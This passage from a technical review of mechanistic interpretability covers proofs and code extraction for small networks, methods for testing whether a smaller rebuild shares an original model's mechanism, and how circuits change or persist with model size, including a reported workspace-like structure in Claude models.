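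The same strategies work for longer inputs. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The proof that checks simpler inputs took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Extending such a proof to a larger network is much harder. Each step of a network's computation contains small unexplained irregularities. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. These errors arose within a single layer, and the IOI rebuild that Gupta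 and colleagues trained has six layers.

### Extracting code from a network

Another way to get a guarantee is to translate what the network has learned into an ordinary program and verify that program. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose this for powerful AI in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that neural networks are better than conventional software at learning an algorithm, but not at running it afterwards. AI tools for interpretability could therefore extract the algorithm as code, along with a proof that the code meets a specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is easy, and they mention a proof checker only 300 lines long.

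They prefer to verify code because they consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. They also want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. The specification for sorting a list is short and precise, but nobody has an equally precise one for recognising a name in a sentence. We might therefore be able to read a program extracted from GPT-2 small but have no exact statement to prove about its name-recognition step.

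Tegmark, Michaud, Liao and colleagues then developed a method that automatically turns small networks into Python (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024). They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers called the hidden state. The method searches for the smallest network that learns the task, simplifies its weights, and looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden state. For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added. The method then looks for the shortest formulas that produce the right updates.

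For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. With clearer variable names, the extracted update is

```
digit = carry XOR s XOR t
carry = (carry + s + t > 1)
```

where `s` and `t` are the next digits of the two numbers. This is how people add on paper, starting from the right.

Michaud and colleagues translated this program into Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly. A computer could also have checked all of the million or so such pairs. But exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible for longer numbers, while the reasoning about the carry doesn't depend on the number of digits.

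The proof is about the program, which is enough if the program replaces the network. It applies to the network only if the two always agree, and Michaud and colleagues tested the network only on samples. They accepted a network if it was perfect on at least one batch of 65,536 inputs. Because this selects the best batch, the simple bound of $3/n$ no longer holds.

The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly by this standard, and the method produced a correct program for 32 of them. Some of the programs are hard to read. For example, one that adds the last five numbers in a list keeps five variables with starting values such as 198 and 482. The method failed on other tasks because the network stored information in continuous values, or because noise left a few wrong entries in the extracted table, so no exact formula fit.

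The 32 networks on which the method succeeded had at most seven numbers in their hidden state, but small size did not guarantee success. The method failed on the network for adding in base 3, which had the same hidden size as the one for binary addition and only one more neuron in part of its output network.

### From a small network to a large one

The networks in these proofs and complete translations are tiny compared with the models studied in most interpretability research. GPT-2 small has about 15,000 times as many weights as the networks of Gross and colleagues, who say it is an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models. Hayes and colleagues worked with models of up to three billion parameters, but replaced only the attention patterns of some heads and proved nothing about the result.

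Accuracy proofs for two networks on the same task also establish a minimum rate of agreement between them. If each has a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3%, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 90.6% of inputs. For most originals, though, nobody can prove anything useful, so researchers would have to connect a proof about the rebuild to the original by comparing the two networks on sampled inputs.

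Suppose a rebuild has a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3%, and it agrees with the original on all of 1,000 random inputs. With 95% confidence, the original's accuracy is then at least 95.0% on inputs of that kind. But if the researchers know the correct answers, they could estimate the original's accuracy from the same inputs without the rebuild, and would probably get a tighter bound.

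## Testing whether the rebuild works the same way inside

Two systems can give the same output for every input and still use different mechanisms. For example, one program might multiply 23 by 14 by adding 23 to a running total fourteen times. Another might use the school method, which multiplies 23 by 4 to get 92 and by 10 to get 230, then adds the results. Both programs get 322, and they agree on every other pair of whole numbers too, so comparing their answers can't distinguish them.

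Looking inside the two programs may not tell them apart either. The number 92 appears in both, because the running total reaches it after four additions. If a researcher resets the 92 to zero, both programs output 230. If she replaces it with 124, the number from the same place in a run on 31 × 14, both output 354.

The answers differ only if the replacement value comes from a run such as 23 × 15. The running total after four additions is still 92 in that run, so the first program answers 322 as before. The school method computes 23 × 5 = 115 at that step, so the second program answers 345. A researcher who stopped after the first two interventions would have concluded that the programs work the same way.

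With neural networks, researchers must also decide what kind of similarity to test for. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine random seeds for each of four model sizes. The heads emerged at about the same point in training in every run, but their positions varied more.

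For a rebuild, what each component does and how the components interact matter most. A six-layer network can't have name movers (heads that copy names) in layer 9, as GPT-2 small does, but it can still send a pointer from the repeated name to its own name movers.

### Ablations, swaps and similar activations

One internal test is to remove corresponding parts from both networks and compare the damage, as Haskins and Adams did with GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2. This measures how much a part matters but not what it does, so removing two heads with different functions can do equal damage. Backup components also distort the comparison. Removing the name mover heads from GPT-2 small does little damage, while removing them from a rebuild without backups would make it fail completely, even if both networks normally work the same way.

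Removing many parts at once does some harm whichever parts they are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare the removal of a circuit with the removal of a random set containing the same numbers of each type of component. They calculate

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

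If removing a random set of parts the same size as the circuit lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, and removing the circuit instead lowers it to 20%, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. A circuit that scores near zero is about as important as the random set.

The multiplication example shows that the result of an interchange intervention depends on which inputs researchers choose. Researchers also have to know where the model represents each variable. The builder of a rebuild with handwritten weights chose those locations, but in the original model researchers have to search for them, and the search can produce false matches.

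Researchers can also compare activations with a score such as CKA, which doesn't require them to locate any variables. But activations can be similar for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. DistilGPT-2, for example, closely resembles GPT-2 small but can't do IOI.

Comparing activations at every step seems more reliable, but it can still mislead. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, suggests that two sorting programs are probably the same if their memory matches after every step. It adds that this reasoning can fail for transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation.

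*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes such a failure in a small logical network with a known mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose features can write directly to several later layers. The one in the paper replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its outputs still matched the network's, but its explanation of how the network produced them was wrong. The usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this, presumably because skipping an intermediate step leaves fewer features active.

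### The congruity score

A similarity score is easier to interpret if we know how similar two networks with the same mechanism usually are. Sun and Toneva (2026) estimate this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by making variants of each model that keep its mechanism. If models A and B share a mechanism, a variant of A should be no easier to match to A than to B. Researchers can therefore test for a shared mechanism without first describing it.

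Each round of the test has three steps:

1. Make two variants of A and two of B by altering components that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Check whether a variant of A is closer to the other variant of A than to a variant of B. Add 1 to the total if it is, or if the distances are equal.
3. Do the same for a variant of B.

To measure distance, Sun and Toneva use linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's, in both directions, and see how much error remains. If $s$ is the total after $n$ rounds, the score is

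$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

| Comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer | $s/n$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

They first tried the score on networks whose mechanisms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions as RASP programs. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways. For example, one checks whether the sorted numbers alternate between odd and even, and another checks whether the gaps between neighbours are all equal. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must include all ten.

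Sun and Toneva compiled each program and used the strict training method of Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 variants of each. The variants had two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution and low between different solutions. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate groups. The score can therefore show that two solutions share a major step, even if their other steps differ.

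### GPT-2 and Pythia on indirect objects

Next, Sun and Toneva tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on IOI. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits, but models within each family use similar ones. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

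Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 across families. A score of 0.13 means that each model's own variants were closer in about 94% of comparisons, assuming they were closer more often than not. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M do IOI the same way, so researchers need to interpret only the smaller one.

Two pairs scored higher than expected: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the name movers in each pair may have something in common, but don't know why these pairs stand out.

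The low scores across families are also hard to attribute to differences in mechanism alone. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and in how they represent positions, which could make their activations less similar even if they did IOI the same way. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to perform by the same mechanism.

The high scores are open to question because of how the formula combines the two directions. Suppose the variants of A are nearly identical, and those of B are scattered widely around them. Each variant of A is then closest to another variant of A, but each variant of B may be closer to A than to another variant of B. In that case, step 2 always adds 1 and step 3 always adds 0, so the congruity is 1 even though the models are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would show whether this affected any of the results.

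The method also depends on earlier interpretability research, since Sun and Toneva had to know each model's IOI circuit to alter only the heads outside it. They argue that researchers don't need the full circuit, only a list of components that can each be removed on its own without harm, which quick methods can find. In GPT-2 small, however, that list could include the backup name movers, which contribute little while the regular name movers work. Variants with altered backups would still complete ordinary sentences, but they would no longer have the same mechanism.

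In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming parts of speech after a few examples such as "tree: noun" and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend more on grammar. The 0.48 is higher than the 0.43 within the sorting group, even though predicting text and naming parts of speech are quite different tasks. A congruity score therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same experiment.

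Sun and Toneva also proved how the similarity of activations limits the possible difference between two mechanisms. They treat each description of a mechanism as the set of all networks that fit it. The distance between two descriptions, $d_{\text{interp}}$, is the farthest that any network in one set is from the nearest network in the other. With several small error terms combined into $e$ and $e'$, their bounds are

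$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e}{L+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e'$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations, and $L$ is the largest factor by which a small change in a circuit can be magnified in the activations. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the widths of the two sets, where a set's width is the greatest distance between any two networks that fit the same description.

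If two models' activations differ by much more than the error, their mechanisms must differ. Similar activations are good evidence of a shared mechanism only if both descriptions are specific enough to make $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ small. The description "Find the names, remove the repeated one and output the other" is too loose, because very different networks fit it.

### Many explanations for one network

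A network can also fit more than one description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some tiny networks. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. It could test that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately and output true for either.

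Méloux and colleagues began by testing every possible circuit in this network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with their activations.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for parts that might carry them out. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm, so passing the test didn't establish which algorithm the network used, or where.

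Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. It may therefore be especially hard to find a unique explanation for a rebuild that learns only one task.

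XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may differ, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

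### Maps that do the work themselves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general objection. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often look for an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They swap one or more of these numbers between runs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the original activations.

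Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.

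Because every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them. It can then calculate the algorithm's variable and, after a swap, output activations that make the network give the required answer. The network passes the test because the map carries out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also saw this in practice, using an IOI algorithm with one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With their most flexible map, an eight-layer neural network, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although such models can't do IOI. The map also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task, though less accurately.

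The theorem is about which maps exist, and researchers may not be able to find them from limited data. In another experiment, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that starts by copying the first input. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% with every map they tried, which they attribute to the maps being too small.

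### Restricting the map and adding controls

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned IOI and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, whereas the eight-layer map gave nearly the same result throughout training. A linear map can therefore show something about what training changed.

But real mechanisms may not always be linear. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which language models appear to store information in other ways. In one of them, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a trigonometric representation of numbers. A linear map could miss such a mechanism, while a more flexible map could appear to find one that isn't there, and there is no agreed way to choose between the two kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

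Testing the map on a network with random weights helps with this choice. If the map works equally well there, its success isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. Researchers addressed a similar problem with probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, by also training them on arbitrary labels. If a probe learned those just as easily, it could simply be memorising the real ones. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have since adapted this control to interchange interventions.

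Researchers can also report how complex a map must be to find the variable. In Pythia-410M, maps with one or two layers failed early in training but eventually worked perfectly. This is evidence that training made the variable easier to find, even though the most flexible map showed no change.

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. A researcher who wants to forecast the network's mistakes could then use a rebuild based on any explanation that forecasts them well, though this won't satisfy someone who wants to know which steps the original takes.

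For those who do want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest one is enough, because a slightly larger circuit could still be the right one. They prefer combining several kinds of evidence and using stricter tests that also account for the parts left out of an explanation. The strictness loss of Gupta and colleagues accounts for those parts in a rebuild. Researchers can't impose it on an original that has already been trained, so they are likely to be less certain about the original's mechanism than about the rebuild's.

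### Circuits that aren't specific to the task

A rebuild may match its specification but differ from the original because the specification is wrong. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits contain the information a specification needs. They studied five language models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They selected the 10% of components that mattered most for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

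They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to score importance. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Circuit made of | Method | Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
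|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent between examples, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits varied greatly between examples but were specific to their tasks, except for IOI, where removing the neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy. This is less surprising if the models do IOI mainly with attention heads, which the neuron circuits leave out.

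The choice of method also made a large difference. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56.

In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of them an attention sink. A builder who based an IOI specification on such a circuit might reproduce general processing that the model needs for almost any task and miss the steps specific to IOI. Testing the rebuild on IOI might not reveal the mistake, because the rebuild could learn the missing steps in its own way during training. The builder could catch the problem earlier by removing other tasks' circuits from the original model and checking whether this harms IOI performance as much as removing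 the IOI circuit does.

A good specification can include components that the model also uses for other tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse operations because this helps them generalise. Induction heads are one example. Wang and colleagues' account of IOI describes what induction heads do in that task and how the heads connect, which a list of important components does not.

Another possible fault is that a circuit combines several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much of the full model's preference for the right answer each circuit preserved, with 1 meaning all of it.

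| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as the separate ones, so a researcher could not tell from its scores that it contained two mechanisms. Almost all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

This can also happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made different versions of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to IOI sentences or changing their grammar, and tested whether the circuit for one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred in both directions. Transfer in one direction could mean that one version uses part of the other's mechanism, so these results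 don't prove that every version has its own mechanism.

They are still a reason to be careful about writing one specification for all IOI sentences. If the original model handles some sentences differently from others, a specification based on the average could describe a mechanism the model doesn't use for any of them. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. A builder could do the same and test the rebuild against each group's circuit.

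## What failed rebuilds show about model size

A small rebuild can fail to do what the original does because the mechanism needs a large model, or for reasons that have little to do with size. Researchers have no standard procedure for telling these reasons apart. The checks below come from reasoning about how rebuilds work, though earlier experiments illustrate several of them.

### Five causes and their checks

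The specification may be wrong, and then even a perfect implementation would behave differently from the original. To check, researchers can write a network's weights by hand to match the specification, then run it and the original on the same inputs. If the handwritten network follows every step and still gives different answers, more training or a larger network won't help.

A rebuild may fail because the model has too little capacity, meaning too few layers or heads, or vectors that are too short. Training wider and deeper networks on the same data can test this. Adhikari's one-head IOI network is an example, since a network with two heads and the same total number of parameters succeeded. However, larger networks are often easier to train, so their success doesn't prove that the small one lacked capacity. Handwritten weights that work in the small architecture would show that it has enough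 capacity. Failing to find such weights proves little, because they may still exist.

Unsuitable data can make a shortcut effective or one of the steps useless. Researchers can change the data without changing the architecture, as Gao and Gao did when their small networks failed to develop a gate.

Training can also fail to find a solution that the architecture and data allow. The game-playing networks in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* are a likely example, because they worked with directly written weights but not when trained from scratch.

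Finally, the smaller model may lack a capability it needs to compute the mechanism's inputs. Researchers can test for this by supplying the missing variable as a clean input, such as a special symbol, and training again.

The training loss helps to separate capacity from training. For a network of size $N$, let $L^*(N)$ be the lowest loss that any choice of weights could reach on the training data, and let $L_0$ be the lowest loss possible at any size. The trained network's excess loss then has two parts:

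$$L_{\text{trained}} - L_0 = \underbrace{L^*(N) - L_0}_{\text{too little capacity}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{trained}} - L^*(N)}_{\text{missed by training}}$$

Nobody knows $L^*(N)$ for a realistic network, but it can't be higher than the loss of a handwritten network of the same architecture. Suppose a trained network guesses between two names, which gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and a handwritten one has a loss of 0.02. Training then accounts for at least 0.67 nats of the excess loss. If the trained network's loss is also close to 0.02 but it fails on new inputs, the data are the more likely problem, because they didn't favour the intended solution over the one the network learned.

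| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Write the weights by hand | The network follows every step but doesn't behave like the original |
| Too little capacity | Train wider and deeper networks on the same data | Only the larger networks succeed |
| Unsuitable data | Change the data but not the size | The small network succeeds |
| Training misses a solution | Compare the losses of trained and handwritten networks | The handwritten network has a much lower loss |
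| Missing upstream capability | Supply the missing variable as a clean input | The small network succeeds |

Researchers can also start from a pretrained model of the same size as the rebuild. Success would show that a network of this size can do the task, but not which of the other obstacles pretraining removed. Pretraining may have provided the upstream capability, a better starting point for training, or even the whole mechanism.

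### One failure taken through the checks

Suppose a large model completes "Mary went to the store with John, a physician. The doctor gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the specification, it recognises that "physician" and "doctor" mean the same, concludes that John is the one giving the drink, and copies the other name. Researchers train a small transformer on sentences with 200 such pairs of words. It does almost perfectly on those pairs, but on 50 new pairs it only guesses between the names. They then run the checks, with these invented results:

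| Network | Input | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary words | 96% |
| Trained rebuild | ordinary words | 50% |
| Handwritten, same size as the rebuild | one symbol per meaning | 100% |
| Trained, same size | one symbol per meaning | 99% |
| Trained, eight times as wide | ordinary words | 51% |
| Trained, same size, ten times as many sentences with the same 200 pairs | ordinary words | 50% |
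| Pretrained on ordinary text, same size, then fine-tuned | ordinary words | 93% |

The handwritten network agrees with the original on 96% of the sentences, so the specification is roughly right, although it leaves out the original's mistakes. The handwritten network also shows that the small architecture has room for every step after the words have been matched. The same architecture learns those steps when each meaning has its own symbol, so the rebuild fails because it can't match the words.

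The rebuild lacks that ability because its training sentences contain no information about the new pairs. No network of any size could learn from them that "physician" means "doctor". Extra width doesn't help, and the rebuild's training loss is already close to zero, so training hasn't missed a solution with a much lower loss. Ordinary text does contain the missing information, and a pretrained network of the rebuild's size can use it.

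A researcher who had compared only the small rebuild with the large original might have concluded that the mechanism needs a large model. Size would be the better explanation only if the small pretrained network also failed and a larger one pretrained on the same text succeeded. Even then, the small network might succeed if it were pretrained on more text.

### Mechanisms that change with size

Some mechanisms seem to depend on model size. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads. Both are attention heads that help language models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". The researchers removed each kind from 12 models and found that performance depended mainly on the function-vector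 heads, especially in the larger models.

A rebuild based on a small model's induction heads could therefore miss most of what a larger model does on the same prompts. But many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, which led Yin and Steinhardt to suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps function-vector heads form. If they are right, a model might lack function-vector heads because its training stopped too early rather than because it was too small.

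*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht and colleagues, 2025) divides copying into two routes. Token induction heads copy text exactly, piece by piece, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. Models need token heads to repeat nonsense and use concept heads to translate words. When the researchers disabled the token heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

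This work doesn't compare a range of model sizes, so it can't show how large a model must be to have both routes. It does suggest that a rebuild could fail if every word in the training data is an arbitrary symbol, because the network would have no meanings to copy and could only learn the token route. Adding a second symbol for each word's meaning would test whether a small network could learn the concept route too.

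An older result shows how claims about model size can become outdated. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models examples with reversed labels, such as pleasant sentences marked "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal and labelled new sentences by their ordinary meaning, while large models could follow it. Large models were also better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar".

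Shi and colleagues (2024) offered a theoretical explanation based on simplified models. They found that smaller networks concentrate on the most important features, while larger ones cover more features and are therefore more easily disrupted by noisy examples. Following reversed labels may therefore partly reflect greater sensitivity to the prompt rather than a separate skill that large models acquire. By 2026, Gao and Gao could study how models with only three to four billion parameters learn "foo" and "bar" labels. They didn't repeat the reversed-label test, but their result shows that this kind of learning doesn't need the hundreds of billions of parameters in the largest models of 2023.

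The results of Wadhwa and colleagues on circuit distillation also hint at an effect of size, because their students came closer to the teacher on one task than on the other. The share of the gap that a student closed is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

For the student with 3 billion parameters, this gives

$$\text{entity tracking: } \frac{0.82-0.72}{0.85-0.72} \approx 77\%, \qquad \text{theory of mind: } \frac{0.65-0.58}{0.76-0.58} \approx 39\%$$

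The smaller model may lack capabilities needed for reasoning about beliefs but not for tracking objects in boxes. But the comparison covers only two tasks, and the two teachers had different training. The heads that Wadhwa and colleagues matched may also have captured more of one mechanism than of the other. Direct fine-tuning on the data used to prepare the teachers closed about 85% of the gap on object tracking and 44% on theory of mind, so theory of mind was harder for the smaller model this way too. This makes a fault in the distillation method less likely, but the cause could still be too little capacity or a missing upstream capability. Supplying a clean label for what each character has seen would be a way to test for a missing capability.

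### Circuits that persist across sizes

The best evidence that mechanisms can survive a change of size comes from Pythia, a set of models of many sizes trained on the same kind of data, with checkpoints published from throughout training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), choosing a pronoun of the right gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each model and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

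The same types of heads appeared at similar points in training whatever the model's size. Induction heads usually formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Small and large models also tended to use the same overall IOI algorithm. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles later in training, but the algorithm stayed in place.

Larger models did have more components in their circuits. Gao and Gao saw an even greater difference in the number of heads that look up labels. A rebuild can therefore have far fewer heads than the original and still use the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva's congruity scores for IOI in Pythia also suggest this.

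More parameters didn't always make learning faster either. Tigges and colleagues also measured the performance of models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, but didn't trace circuits in them. On IOI, these two learned at about the same rate as the model with 160 million parameters, and more slowly than the models of sizes in between.

However, the researchers chose tasks that even their smaller models could learn, and all but the weakest model ended up performing about equally well. A small model is most likely to have the complete mechanism for tasks like these, so the study can't rule out that the mechanism changes on tasks that only large models do well. Yin and Steinhardt's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the study, because a model can keep its IOI circuit as it grows and still come to rely on different heads for learning new tasks from examples.

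The Pythia circuits also differed from the one in GPT-2 small in a way unrelated to size. Copy-suppression heads lower the scores of names the model already expects. In GPT-2 small they work against the correct answer, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's score. A builder who used one family's circuit as the specification for the other could get this step backwards even if the models were the same size.

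### Claude's global workspace

Anthropic's Claude models are a harder case. In global workspace theory, many specialised brain processes work separately, and a small part of their information enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Claude has something with a similar function. The paper took no position on whether this involves subjective experience.

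They found it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose researchers slightly change the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This affects the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. The lens averages the effect over positions and about a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

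Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the list in the middle layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the finding, replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

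Each word in the vocabulary has such a direction, but typically only about 25 are active at once in the middle layers. Together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few such directions the J-space.

Researchers blocked the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see which abilities depend on it. At every position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to produce. Some abilities survived even with the widest band of layers, while others fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

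| Almost unaffected | Badly damaged |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions that need two linked facts |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising and translating |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Recalling answers to trivia questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

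Accuracy on questions with two linked facts fell almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if Claude could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

A more targeted experiment used eight passages in which the language was obvious but never named. The researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks use the same information, but only naming the author depends on its representation in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues call this selectivity, and it is the hardest part of the finding to reproduce.

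The researchers don't know how the workspace changes with model size, and suggest that smaller models might have an equally rich one, a less reliable one, or none. In one experiment on how models describe experience, blocking the J-space made three larger Claude models write in a more mechanical style, but they stayed coherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed. Its workspace may be less separate from its other processing, or the blocking may have been too strong for a smaller model.

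### How small a model has one?

Others soon tried the lens on open models. An online guide, *The Jacobian lens*, describes a partial reproduction in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The lens found the expected intermediate words in all six test cases, but this involved only reading activations, not changing them. The Hugging Face article's test of Gemma 3 4B also involved only reading activations. In that test, "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 for a prompt about the animal that spins webs.

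No one seems to have reproduced the causal effects in an ordinary transformer with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. *JLence*, an unreviewed personal project, tested two Qwen and two Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports reproducing five of the original study's six main findings. In the smallest model, replacing "France" with "China" changed the continent from Europe to Asia, the language from French to Chinese and the currency from the euro to the renminbi.

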